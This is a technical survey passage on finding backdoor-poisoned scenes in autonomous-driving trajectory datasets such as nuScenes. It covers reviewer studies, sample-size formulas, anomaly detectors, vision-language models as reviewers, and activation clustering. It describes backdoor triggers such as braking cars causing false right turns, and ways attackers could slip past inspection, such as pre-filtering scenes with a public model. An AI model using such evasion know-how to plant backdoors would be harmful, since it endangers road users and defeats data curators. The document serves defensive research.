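A reasonable first study would test the attack in which a braking car triggers a false right turn. The researchers would draw 200 poisoned scenes at random from the training set, and 200 clean nuScenes scenes that include genuine braking and right turns. All 400 would come from different recordings, so that no reviewer sees the same street at the same moment twice.

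The main group would be 40 people who have annotated or worked with driving data. After a briefing that describes the attack and a few practice scenes, each would judge 30 poisoned scenes, 30 clean ones and 6 with an obvious fault. They would see each scene animated from above, with the map, the past motion and the label in different colours, and could replay it. At 30 seconds per scene, the 66 scenes would take 33 minutes. The group would give 1,200 answers on poisoned scenes, six for each scene, and another 1,200 on clean ones.

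With the same invented correlations as before, the divisor is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 + 29 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, so each set of 1,200 answers carries about as much information as 350 independent ones. If reviewers flag around 30% of the scenes, the interval is about ±5 points for each rate and about ±7 points for the difference between them. If reviewers can't tell the scenes apart, the interval for d′ would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.2, which is narrow enough to distinguish an attack like WaNet from one that people can't see.

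A second group of 40 would get the same briefing but find only 3 poisoned scenes among 60, to measure the effect of rarity. Their 120 answers on poisoned scenes would give a hit rate to within about 9 points, enough to detect a drop of around 15 points from the main group. A third group of 40 would see the half-and-half mix without any warning and look for recording errors. (How many scenes a curator has to review in a whole dataset is a separate calculation.)

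The analysis should examine results by scene and by reviewer as well as on average. An attacker could discard the false right turns that leave the road, so the hit rate for the remaining scenes matters more than the overall rate. The researchers should also look at the best reviewers separately, since one annotator who recognises the pattern may be enough to expose the attack. With 30 poisoned scenes each, some people will do well by luck, so the researchers should test the top few on a fresh set of scenes before calling them experts. A mixed-effects regression, which gives each reviewer a personal threshold and each scene its own level of oddness, can estimate the differences between reviewers and between scenes together.

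The correlations are the weakest part of the plan because nobody can know them until the first answers come in. A pilot in which eight people all judge the same 40 scenes would take an afternoon and give a rough idea of both correlations. The main study needs more scenes if people agree strongly about which ones look strange, and more reviewers if a few flag almost everything and others almost nothing.

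## Working out how many scenes to inspect

A curator who knows a reviewer's hit rate can quickly calculate how many scenes to inspect for a good chance of finding at least one that is poisoned. Plant and livestock inspectors use the same calculation because they can't examine every fruit in a shipment or every cow in a country.

### From a hit rate to a sample size

Suppose a share $p$ of the dataset is poisoned and the reviewer flags a poisoned scene with probability $h$. A randomly chosen scene then has a probability of $ph$ of being both poisoned and flagged. The chance that $n$ random scenes produce no such find is $(1 - ph)^n$. For a 99% chance of at least one find, this can be at most 0.01, so

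$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1 - ph)}$$

| Poisoning rate | Perfect reviewer | Hit rate 80% | Hit rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 56 | 152 |
| 5% | 90 | 113 | 305 |
| 1% | 459 | 574 | 1,533 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 5,755 | 15,349 |

The number of scenes to inspect is roughly $4.6/(ph)$, where $p$ is the poisoning rate and $h$ is the hit rate, so halving either rate doubles the number. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the nuScenes training set would contain 32 poisoned scenes, and a perfect reviewer who never drew the same scene twice would need to inspect about 4,300 scenes, compared with 4,603 if scenes could be drawn more than once.

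*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, which covers a disease of cattle, gives a sample of 106 herds for a test that catches 80% of cases, a threshold of 3.5% of herds and 95% confidence. The formula also gives 106 when 0.05 replaces 0.01 to match that confidence level.

IPPC's *ISPM 31* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, warns inspectors not to assume that they catch every infested item. The same caution applies to reviewing driving scenes. If a curator assumes a perfect reviewer and has 90 scenes inspected, but the reviewer recognizes only 30% of the poisoned scenes they see, the chance of detecting an attack that poisons 5% of scenes is only 74%.

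The standard also explains why inspecting a fixed percentage gives inconsistent results. If 1% of scenes are poisoned, a perfect reviewer who checks 2% of nuScenes, or 644 scenes, will almost certainly find a poisoned one. In a dataset of 1,000 scenes, 2% is only 20 scenes, and the chance falls to 18%.

The curator has to choose $p$ without knowing whether there is an attack. A sensible choice is the lowest rate at which an attack would do harm, but for trajectory prediction that rate is uncertain. Messaoud and colleagues tested no rate below 5%, so their results don't show whether 1% would also work. If the curator finds no poisoned scenes in the sample, they can say with 99% confidence that the rate is below the chosen $p$, but not that it is zero.

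### Recordings and reviewers

The formula assumes that every inspected scene is an independent draw, which may not hold in nuScenes because each recording contains about fifty overlapping scenes. Suppose an attacker poisons every scene in 5% of the recordings. A curator who inspects 90 scenes from 90 different recordings has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned scene, but the chance falls to 37% if the 90 scenes come from nine recordings, ten from each.

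*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by $1 + (b - 1)\rho$, a simpler version of the divisor used for human tests. Here $b$ is the number of scenes from each recording (10) and $\rho$ is the correlation between them (1), so the curator would need 900 scenes. Taking one scene per recording avoids the problem without adding scenes to inspect.

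Differences between reviewers also affect the chance of finding an attack. Suppose half of all reviewers catch 60% of poisoned scenes and the other half catch none, for an average of 30%. If one randomly chosen reviewer inspects all 305 scenes, the chance of finding an attack that poisons 5% of scenes is about 50%, because half of reviewers would catch nothing. Splitting the scenes among ten randomly chosen reviewers raises the chance to about 97%.

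### What happens to the flagged scenes

Reviewers also flag clean scenes. The table assumes that they flag 30% of poisoned scenes (the hit rate) and 5% of clean ones (the false alarm rate). Both rates are invented. The table uses the sample sizes from the formula.

| Poisoning rate | Scenes inspected | Poisoned scenes flagged, on average | Clean scenes flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 305 | 4.6 | 14 |
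| 1% | 1,533 | 4.6 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 15,349 | 4.6 | 767 |

The formula adjusts the sample size to keep the number of flagged poisoned scenes constant, but the number of false alarms grows with the sample. Someone then has to investigate every flagged scene. The quickest way is to watch the camera video or, if there is none, to compare overlapping scenes from the same recording. Searching for similar scenes also helps, because a driver's odd manoeuvre may be unique, while a poisoned scene at a 5% poisoning rate should have about 1,600 others like it.

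A poisoned scene also counts as a miss if someone flags it but the follow-up clears it. If the follow-up confirms 80% of the poisoned scenes that reach it, the effective hit rate drops from 30% to 24%, and the sample needed at a 5% poisoning rate grows from 305 to 382 scenes.

Some curators will have no video or other way to check whether a flag is correct. They can still compare the number of flags with the number expected from false alarms alone, but they will need to inspect far more scenes. With the rates above, reviewers would flag 5% of scenes in a clean dataset and 6.25% in one that is 5% poisoned. To detect that difference 99% of the time, while wrongly classifying a clean dataset as poisoned 5% of the time, they would have to inspect about 5,400 scenes. They would also need to know the false alarm rate very precisely, because an error of one percentage point would hide most of the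 1.25-point difference.

Disease surveys have the same difficulty. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a tapeworm test that detects 94% of infections and gives false positives in 4% of healthy cases. For 99% confidence that fewer than 1% are infected, a sample of 500 may contain at most 15 positive results. But a sample of that size from a region with no infections would produce 20 false positives on average, so the region would pass only about 15% of the time. With a sample of 7,500, it would pass 93% of the time.

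### The clustering experiment

Messaoud and colleagues tried to reduce inspection by grouping similar scenes first. They clustered the future paths from 9,041 nuScenes scenes, some of them poisoned, using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups of similar items. This method needs only the paths, whereas other defences cluster a trained model's internal activations. They assumed that a person who looks at a poisoned scene will always recognise it, which makes the hit rate 100%.

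They then counted the poisoned scenes in each cluster and calculated how many scenes a person would have to inspect there to have at most a 1% chance of missing the attack. If half the scenes in a cluster are poisoned, seven are enough, because the chance that all seven are clean is $0.5^7$, or about 0.008. If 90% are poisoned, two are enough. The total across all clusters was fewer than 200 inspections, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

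But a curator can't do this calculation, because it uses the true share of poisoned scenes in each cluster, which the curator doesn't know before inspecting the scenes. The calculation also gives no answer for a cluster without poisoned scenes, since no number of inspections would find one there. The researchers can leave such clusters out, but the curator doesn't know which they are.

The total isn't particularly low either. Plain random sampling needs 90 scenes at a 5% poisoning rate with the same perfect reviewer, and it requires no clustering. Messaoud and colleagues found that using fewer clusters generally reduces the number of inspections, so some settings may need fewer than 90.

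A curator could use clusters without knowing the shares by inspecting the same number of scenes in each. Suppose there are $k$ clusters of equal size and all the poisoned scenes are in one of them. That cluster's poisoned share is $pk$, so with a perfect reviewer the total number of inspections is

$$k \times \frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1 - pk)}$$

If $pk$ is small, this comes to about $4.6/p$, the same as for random sampling. Clustering saves much work only if it isolates the poisoned scenes almost completely. At a 5% poisoning rate with 20 equal clusters, one cluster could consist entirely of poisoned scenes, so the curator could inspect one scene per cluster, or 20 in total, instead of 90 with random sampling. If only 30% of the scenes in that cluster were poisoned, an overall rate of 1.5%, the curator would need to inspect 13 per cluster, or 260 in total, compared with 305 for random sampling.

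Clustering might help more by raising the hit rate. One car stopping in two seconds looks ordinary, but thirty nearly identical stops side by side probably don't. This is a guess, because Messaoud and colleagues did not run a test with reviewers.

### How the conclusion changed

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Messaoud and colleagues call clustering "a promising candidate to support manual inspection". The abstract of their April 2024 paper for the Swiss Transport Research Conference reverses this. It reports that "neither offroad detection nor masking nor clustering beat manual inspection of random samples". (Masking means hiding some of the vehicles' past movements from the model during training.)

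The comparison between 90 and 200 scenes may explain the change, but Messaoud and colleagues don't give this as their reason. The 2024 paper has no section on defences, so the new claim has no experiment or calculation to support it. The paper's conclusion still recommends clustering to reduce inspection, which contradicts the abstract. The paper also contains a placeholder for a missing reference, so the conclusion may be left over from the earlier version.

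Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed journal version, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors*. A later abstract of the project proposes a defence for use while the car is driving, and mentions neither clustering nor inspection. The defence measures how much attention the model pays to each nearby vehicle and ignores any vehicle with an unusually high value. According to the abstract, this neutralises the triggers without making predictions on clean data worse. Even if it works, the defence leaves the poisoned scenes in the training set, so it doesn't help a curator decide whether to accept the data.

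### Finding one poisoned scene or removing them all

All the sample sizes so far are for finding at least one poisoned scene. Removing every poisoned scene takes much more work. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that being certain an infection is absent would require testing every individual with a perfect test. For a dataset, a reviewer who never makes mistakes would have to inspect every scene.

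At a 5% rate, the nuScenes training set has about 1,609 poisoned scenes among 32,186. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each scene, one pass through the whole set takes 268 hours, compared with 45 minutes for a sample of 90. Real reviewers also miss some scenes on each pass. After $r$ independent passes, the expected number of poisoned scenes left is

$$1{,}609 \times (1 - h)^r$$

To have a 99% chance that none are left, this number has to fall to about 0.01.

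| Hit rate | Time to find one (99% chance) | Poisoned scenes left after one full pass | Passes to remove all (99% chance) | Time to remove all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 minutes | 0 | 1 | 268 hours |
| 80% | 57 minutes | 322 | 8 | 2,100 hours |
| 30% | 2.5 hours | 1,126 | 34 | 9,100 hours |

These times don't include following up on flagged scenes. The passes are also unlikely to be independent, because a scene that fools one reviewer will often fool the next, and some scenes may fool everyone. With a false alarm rate of 5% per pass, 34 independent passes would flag more than 80% of the clean scenes at least once, so deleting every flagged scene would remove most of the dataset.

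A curator who finds one poisoned scene rarely has to look for the others this way. If the scenes came from an outside supplier, the curator can reject the whole delivery, much as a country may refuse a plant shipment after finding a single pest. The curator can also search the dataset for scenes with a similar trigger or label. In the cattle surveys, a positive test similarly leads to follow-up of the animal's whole herd. This search works best if the attacker used one fixed pattern, and it could miss a second backdoor with a different trigger.

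You can't estimate the size of an attack well from one poisoned scene. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* similarly notes that a single positive result doesn't show that the infection rate is above the threshold used to plan the sample. If a perfect reviewer finds one poisoned scene among 90, the 95% confidence interval for the poisoning rate runs from about 0.03% to 6%. In nuScenes, that is between nine and nearly two thousand poisoned scenes.

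### When targeted sampling helps

A curator with good reason to suspect some scenes more than others can inspect fewer scenes by focusing on those instead of sampling at random. For example, with the false right turn at a poisoning rate of 5%, about 32% of the scenes found by the off-road check are poisoned. For a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scene, a perfect reviewer needs to inspect 12 off-road scenes instead of 90 random ones, and a reviewer with a 30% hit rate needs 46 instead of 305. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a perfect reviewer would need about 510 off-road scenes instead of 4,603 random ones.

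The same strategy fails for the braking response, because those poisoned scenes seem to stay on the road. A curator could inspect every off-road scene in the dataset without finding a poisoned one, however many poisoned scenes the dataset contained.

The IPPC standard allows targeted sampling if the only purpose is to find a pest and the inspectors know where it is likely to be. Under the standard, though, a targeted sample can't support a statement about the whole shipment. A curator can check the likely places and still draw conclusions about the whole dataset by taking one targeted sample and one random one. Adding 12 off-road scenes to 90 random ones takes six more minutes at 30 seconds per scene, and the random scenes still protect against attacks that stay on the road.

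Knowing where the data came from can help even more. If one untrusted supplier provided 10% of the scenes and is the only possible attacker, an overall poisoning rate of 5% means that half of that supplier's scenes are poisoned, so a perfect reviewer needs to inspect only seven of them. Over-represented manoeuvres are another good target. If a braking pattern occurs in 1% of clean scenes and in every poisoned one, 84% of the scenes with that pattern are poisoned at a 5% rate. Inspecting three of them would be enough, though a curator who already suspected that pattern would probably inspect more.

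## Testing samples against anomaly detectors

Targeted sampling only helps if the curator knows which scenes to target. An anomaly detector can help by scoring how far each scene departs from normal traffic. It learns what is normal from data the curator trusts, so unlike many data-cleansing methods, it doesn't need a model trained on the suspect scenes.

### How a detector scores a scene

One approach is to turn each scene into a short list of numbers, called features, and check how many clean scenes have similar ones. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, get the features from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. They trained it on 1.5-second pieces of normal driving and used the compressed version $z$ as the features. Apart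 from a constant factor, the density of clean examples around $z$ is

$$\hat{p}(z) \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the features of the clean examples and $h$ sets how close an example must be to count. A clean example at distance $h$ adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance $3h$ adds only 0.01. A low density means that the driving has few clean neighbours and is therefore suspicious. A related method, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around the clean features and scores a scene by its distance from that boundary.

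Reconstruction detectors score a recorded path by its distance from the autoencoder's rebuilt version. The autoencoder compresses each path into a few numbers, which can't store every detail, so it learns to rebuild common paths well and tends to rebuild unusual ones badly.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, include a detector simple enough to calculate by hand. It reconstructs a path by assuming that the car keeps the velocity of its first two positions, and scores the path by the average error. Suppose the braking car of Messaoud and colleagues starts braking from 10 m/s at the beginning of a nuScenes history. Its four positions are 0, 4.4, 7.5 and 9.4 m along the road, while constant velocity would put it at 0, 4.4, 8.8 and 13.1 m. The average error is 1.25 m, compared with almost nothing for a car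 at a steady speed, but any real car that brakes equally hard would also score 1.25 m.

A likelihood detector takes the surroundings into account. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) scores a path $x$ in a context $C$ (the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent motion) as $-\log p(x \mid C)$. In a simplified version that ignores the exact path, a right turn scores about 1.2 at a junction where 30% of cars turn right, and about 4.6 where only 1% do.

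To calculate the likelihood of a whole path, Guillen-Perez first reduces its 160 coordinates to 12 numbers, which are the weights of typical path shapes. A network trained on recorded driving then moves this 12-number point $z_1$ step by step to a point $z_0$ in a standard normal distribution with density $p_0$. The likelihood depends on where the point lands and on how much the network stretches the space along the way:

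$$\log p(z_1 \mid C) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \text{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_t}\right)dt$$

Here $v$ is the velocity at which the network moves points from the normal distribution to real paths. The trace measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart, and more spreading means a lower likelihood. *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the same principle to objects in video, but uses a fixed series of reversible steps instead of continuous movement.

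A curator would have to change two details of Guillen-Perez's method. First, reducing a path to 12 numbers filters out jitter, including the constantly changing acceleration that exposed the attack paths of Zhang and colleagues. The curator should therefore also score the part of the path that the 12 numbers leave out. Second, the context includes the lane closest to the car's final position. If that means the end of the path being scored, the curator should remove this lane from the context. Otherwise the detector is given the right-turn lane as the car's destination, and a false right turn only has to be smooth to look normal.

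### Published detectors

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for several detectors of odd vehicle paths.

| Study | Test data | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiederer and colleagues, 2021 | simulated motorway with two cars | feature density | 0.86 |
| | | constant velocity | 0.83 |
| Wiederer and colleagues, 2022 | Argoverse traffic with one simulated car | best autoencoder | 0.77 |
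| | | constant velocity | 0.72 |
| Jiao and colleagues, 2023 | Argoverse 1 and 2 with attack paths | autoencoder | 0.77–0.83 |
| | | one-class SVM | 0.54–0.64 |
| | | classifier trained on attack paths | 0.93–0.98 |
| Guillen-Perez, 2026 | hard braking and swerving in Waymo data | likelihood | 0.77 |
| | | hard-braking rule | 0.68 |

None of these studies tested a detector on poisoned training data. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It tested detectors on past vehicle paths that an attacker had optimised to mislead an already trained prediction model. An autoencoder did fairly well without having seen an attack. The best detector was a classifier trained on both normal and attack paths, so a curator would already need examples of the attack to train it.

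That classifier also did worse on a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. Jiao and colleagues trained it on paths that push the prediction sideways, then tested it on paths that cause errors in any direction. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.93 when they trained it on the same kind of attack. A simpler classifier fell from 0.86 to 0.58, which is close to guessing. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* claims that anomaly detectors easily identify earlier attack paths, but these results support "easily" only for detectors trained on similar attacks.

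A constant-velocity model has nothing to learn, yet on the simulated motorway it beat several neural networks, including one with an AUC of only 0.56. Studies that report a poisoned dataset getting past a neural detector should therefore report results for simple baselines too. Rules can also catch attacks. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a check for impossible changes of heading flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes.

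A poisoning test could copy the 2022 benchmark's use of control scenes. In that benchmark, a person steered one car by keyboard through a replay of recorded traffic, in 80 abnormal sequences and 80 normal ones. The normal sequences are the controls, because a detector that merely recognised keyboard driving would flag them too.

### How to run the test

The evaluator needs three datasets: clean scenes to fit the detector, other clean scenes to set the threshold, and a test set that mixes poisoned scenes with clean ones. All scenes from one recording should go into the same set. Otherwise the data used to fit the detector will include near-copies of the scenes used to set the threshold. Scores for the threshold scenes will then be too low, and the threshold will cause more false alarms on new data than expected.

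A detector fitted on the suspect data can rate poisoned scenes as normal. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 1,600 scenes in the nuScenes training set share a false manoeuvre. If their features are similar, each poisoned scene has about 1,600 close neighbours, while a genuine emergency stop may have ten. A density detector would then rate the poisoned scene as about 160 times more normal than the emergency stop.

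The evaluator sets the threshold using only the clean scores. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the evaluator scores 1,000 clean scenes and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Even if those scenes are independent, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If they come from only 20 recordings, the uncertainty is much larger.

The threshold also has to be set for whole scenes. If a detector flags 1% of clean vehicles and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one vehicle in 18% of clean scenes with 20 vehicles. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) shows a similar effect with a detector that flags pedestrian paths when prediction models are too uncertain about them. The threshold was apparently high enough that only 3% or 4% of normal time steps should exceed it. But one time step above the threshold was enough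 to flag a whole path, and the detector flagged 869 of 6,230 normal paths, or 13.9%.

The evaluator can now score the test set and report the hit rate at false alarm rates such as 1% and 5%, alongside the AUC. The evaluator should not tune the detector on the poisoned scenes used in the test. In 2022, Wiederer and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled test data to choose the settings of their one-class SVMs, and acknowledged that this gave those detectors a small advantage. Tuning on separate examples of the attack is legitimate, but it makes the test adaptive, and the evaluator should disclose this in the report.

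### What the flags are worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned scenes and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows what happens when a curator runs it on the 32,186 training instances in nuScenes.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned scenes flagged | Clean scenes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,448 | 1,529 | 49% |
| 1% | 290 | 1,593 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 145 | 1,601 | 8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the scenes in each row are clean. To keep precision near 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

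A precision of 8% is still useful for detecting an attack. A reviewer who recognizes every poisoned scene would need to inspect 54 flagged scenes for a 99% chance of finding one, compared with 919 scenes drawn at random. Removing the poisoned scenes is harder. At the 5% rate, reviewing all 2,977 flagged scenes would take about 25 hours at 30 seconds each, and about 160 poisoned scenes would remain in the unflagged data.

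These figures are also optimistic. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have an AUC of about 0.98, but detectors that haven't seen the attack are closer to 0.77. If clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.77 means a hit rate of only 27% at a 5% false alarm rate. With 5% of the data poisoned, precision would then be 22%.

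That conversion is rough, but it fits the one published figure that allows a direct check. It predicts that the best autoencoder in the 2022 benchmark would need a false alarm rate of about 73% to catch 95% of the anomalies, and the reported rate is 76%. At that setting, the autoencoder would flag more than 23,000 clean scenes in nuScenes. The pedestrian detector also raised many false alarms, even at a more reasonable setting. It caught 211 of 230 abnormal paths, but only about a fifth of the paths it flagged were abnormal.

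### Rare but genuine driving

An anomaly detector flags unusual driving, much of which is genuine. For example, in *CausalTAD* (2024), a study of abnormal routes, an existing detector gave a normal trip a high anomaly score because its combination of origin and destination was missing from the training data.

Emergency braking is the hardest case for a curator. Guillen-Perez counts a scene as an anomaly if a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² or swerves sharply, and the reported AUC of 0.77 measures how well the detector finds such scenes. But these scenes come from real recordings, so to a curator they are clean, and a high score for them is a false alarm. The 2022 benchmark instead labels ordinary braking as normal. A curator needs to know whether the recorded event really happened, and neither set of labels is based on that.

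Guillen-Perez's results also show that ordinary driving can have a likelihood close to that of an emergency. The log-likelihoods of ordinary scenes form two groups, with simple driving around 165 and complex city traffic around 55. Critical events are around 50. A threshold that catches most critical events would also flag a lot of complex but safe driving.

Deleting every flagged scene can therefore do more harm than the overall false alarm rate suggests. Suppose 1% of clean nuScenes scenes, or about 300, contain hard braking. A detector could flag 60% of them and still have an overall false alarm rate of 5%. The curator would then lose most of the examples from which a prediction model learns what a car does in an emergency. Deleting the flagged scenes might not weaken the backdoor much either. With a braking trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, 84% of the scenes with hard braking would have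 the false response. If the detector reacts only to the braking, it flags clean and poisoned hard-braking scenes equally often, so the false response would still appear in 84% of those that remain.

The evaluator should report the false alarm rate separately for clean scenes with rare manoeuvres such as hard braking and sharp turns. If the detector flags 60% of poisoned hard-braking scenes and 60% of clean ones, it is detecting the hard braking rather than the poisoning.

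### Triggers made of normal manoeuvres

In one of *IMPOSITION*'s hand-designed scenarios, several cars copy the self-driving car's movements. Each of them drives normally, so a detector that scores one vehicle at a time has no abnormal behavior to detect.

Chen and colleagues' attack is an even clearer example, because the trigger is two cars passing at once and one passing car alone is harmless. Suppose a detector scores each vehicle separately and gives the scene the highest of those scores, as Wiederer and colleagues did in 2021. If all the passing cars drive alike, scenes with and without the trigger get the same score. (As printed, their formula takes the highest density, which would pick the most normal vehicle, so they presumably reverse the sign.)

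Giving a detector every vehicle's path doesn't necessarily improve detection. In the 2022 benchmark, an autoencoder given all the vehicles' paths had an AUC of 0.768, and one given only the target vehicle's path had 0.766. Adding the map lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.753. All three were trained to reconstruct only the target vehicle's path, so learning which combinations of manoeuvres are normal would have done little to reduce their training error. A detector meant to catch abnormal combinations should score the vehicles' paths jointly, or at least in pairs.

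Pourkeshavarz and colleagues claim that the poisoned samples in *IMPOSITION* follow the same distribution as the clean ones. Their evidence comes from two defences that act on the model or its training, but they ran no detector on the data alone. The claim also conflicts with their requirement that the scenario be rare in normal traffic. If a rare combination of movements appears in 5% of the dataset, the distribution of combinations has changed, even if the distribution of each car's movements hasn't.

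### Comparing scenes with each other

A scene can look normal by itself and still be one of 1,600 suspiciously similar scenes. Tests that compare scenes with each other check for this repetition, and they work best with a trusted dataset from the same cities and sensors.

One such test trains a classifier to tell suspect scenes from trusted ones, using equal numbers of each. On a typical clean scene, the classifier does no better than chance. But if a pattern is $r$ times as common in the suspect data, the best possible classifier gives scenes with that pattern a probability of $r/(1+r)$ of being suspect. For a manoeuvre that occurs in 5% of clean scenes, a 5% poisoning rate doubles its frequency, and the probability is 67%. For one that occurs in 0.1%, the same poisoning rate raises the frequency 51-fold, and the probability is 98%. Unlike counting manoeuvres, this test doesn't require the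 curator to define the patterns in advance, although the classifier's input features must capture the pattern.

The classifier's AUC is a poor summary of this test. If 5% of the suspect scenes were poisoned and the classifier detected every one, the AUC would still be only 0.525, because the other 95% are no different from the trusted scenes. A curator should look at the highest-scoring scenes instead. The classifier should score only recordings that it didn't train on, or it will separate the datasets by the streets it has memorised.

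Another test counts pairs of scenes that nearly match in some part an attacker might repeat, such as the target vehicle's future path or the speeds of the hardest-braking car. If all 1,609 poisoned scenes match each other, they make about 1.3 million pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there are 32 poisoned scenes and only 496 pairs, so the number of matching pairs falls much faster than the poisoning rate. Genuine traffic also produces many near-copies, because cars waiting at red lights all have the same path, so the curator needs the same count from trusted data for comparison. The curator should leave out pairs from the same recording, since overlapping scenes match anyway.

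A curator can also look for cars that copy each other within a scene by measuring the difference between their speeds. Two real cars may match closely for two seconds in steady traffic, but hundreds of close matches during turns or braking would be strange. A match in one scene is only weak evidence, so the curator tests the whole dataset by comparing its number of such matches with the number in trusted data.

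An attacker can weaken these tests by varying the trigger and the false response. But the backdoor works only if the poisoned scenes share something the model can learn, so some repetition probably has to remain. The curator has to choose features that capture this repetition, which is difficult.

### Language and vision-language models as reviewers

A general AI model can review scenes without any training on traffic data and can give reasons for its answers, but one did badly in an early test. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, gave GPT-4 Vision, a model that takes images and text, the 60 samples that three people had judged in the CAT test. Each sample consisted of a picture, its class label and a list of attributes such as wing colour. Half of the samples were poisoned, and in those the attack had changed some of the attributes.

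In three runs of the test, GPT-4 Vision reportedly classified 43% to 48% of all samples correctly and caught 87% to 97% of the poisoned ones. These rates fit only one set of counts, in which it flagged all 30 clean samples in every run and 26, 28 and 29 of the 30 poisoned ones. Its false alarm rate was therefore 100%, so its high hit rate doesn't show that it can tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

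The prompt may partly explain the result. GPT-4 Vision had to answer 1 if the sample was poisoned and 0 otherwise, with no explanation of the attack, no clean example and no indication of how common poisoning was. Repeating the test on the same 60 samples also adds little evidence, because the model may make the same mistakes again. GPT-4 Vision is several generations old, so the result is mainly a warning about test design and is weak evidence of what current models can do.

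In a 2025 test by Liao and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-VL model flagged very few of their poisoned lane images. Without a flag rate for clean images, we can't rule out that the model flagged few images of any kind.

Vision-language models can also search driving records by description. Guillen-Perez describes an earlier system, Semantic-Drive, that uses them to find events such as "erratic jaywalking". This works for known categories but only finds what a person can put into words. A curator who suspects false right turns could search for cars that turn without slowing down, but couldn't search for a trigger they hadn't thought of.

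The evaluator should give an AI reviewer the same kind of test as a human reviewer, with clean scenes, control scenes and a few obvious faults. Asking for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 is better than asking for yes or no, because the evaluator can set the threshold on separate clean scenes. A model that would answer yes for every scene might still give poisoned scenes higher scores. The evaluator should publish the prompt and the model's exact version. They should also try several ways of presenting a scene, since a model may fail to detect something in a table of coordinates that it would detect in an overhead drawing.

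The evaluator should also give the model scenes in batches, as with human reviewers, and a program can easily regroup them many times. But the attacker can run the same test with a public model before releasing the data and drop every scene it flags. A stealth claim based on an AI reviewer is therefore more convincing if the evaluator also tries a model that the attacker didn't use to select the scenes.

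## Testing samples against data cleansing

Unlike anomaly detectors, many data-cleansing methods train a prediction model on the suspect data, because learning a backdoor leaves traces in the model. The curator looks for these traces in the model's internal activations or in how its error on each scene changes during training, then removes the suspicious scenes and trains a new model on the rest. Other methods keep every scene but smooth the recorded paths or limit how much any single scene can change the model.

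Papers on trajectory attacks rely heavily on tests against these methods as evidence of stealth. Researchers usually apply a defence, trigger the backdoor again and report that the attack still works.

### How the methods work

Activation clustering starts with a model trained on the suspect data. For each class, such as "dog", the curator collects the activations of the model's last hidden layer, which are the numbers it computes just before its output, and splits them into two clusters with k-means. If the class contains real dogs and poisoned pictures of cats, the two may fall into separate clusters. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the curator removes the smaller cluster.

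Spectral signatures, a related method, gives every sample an outlier score. Write $h_i$ for the activations of sample $i$, $\bar{h}$ for the average over its class, and $v$ for the direction in which the activations of that class vary most (the first singular vector, with length 1). The score is

$$\tau_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h})\cdot v\right)^2$$

The curator removes the samples with the highest scores. Alex and colleagues removed 15% of the data, which would be about 4,800 scenes in the nuScenes training set. If 5% of the training set were poisoned, at least 3,200 of the removed scenes would be clean.

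Both methods assume that the data has classes. A trajectory dataset has none, because each label is a path, so a curator has to adapt the methods, for example by sorting scenes into right turns, left turns and stops. Sorting can make a big difference to spectral signatures. Suppose a share $p$ of a group is poisoned, and the average activations of its poisoned and clean scenes are a distance $\delta$ apart. If the natural variance along the line between the two averages is $\sigma^2$, the total variance along it is

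$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

The score picks out the poisoned scenes only if this variance is larger than the variance in other directions. Suppose the strongest natural difference, perhaps between fast and slow cars, has a variance of $10\sigma^2$. If 5% of the whole dataset is poisoned, the distance $\delta$ would have to be about $14\sigma$. If 10% of clean scenes contain a right turn and every poisoned scene has a false one, 34% of the right turns are poisoned. Among right turns alone, $\delta$ would only have to be about $6\sigma$.

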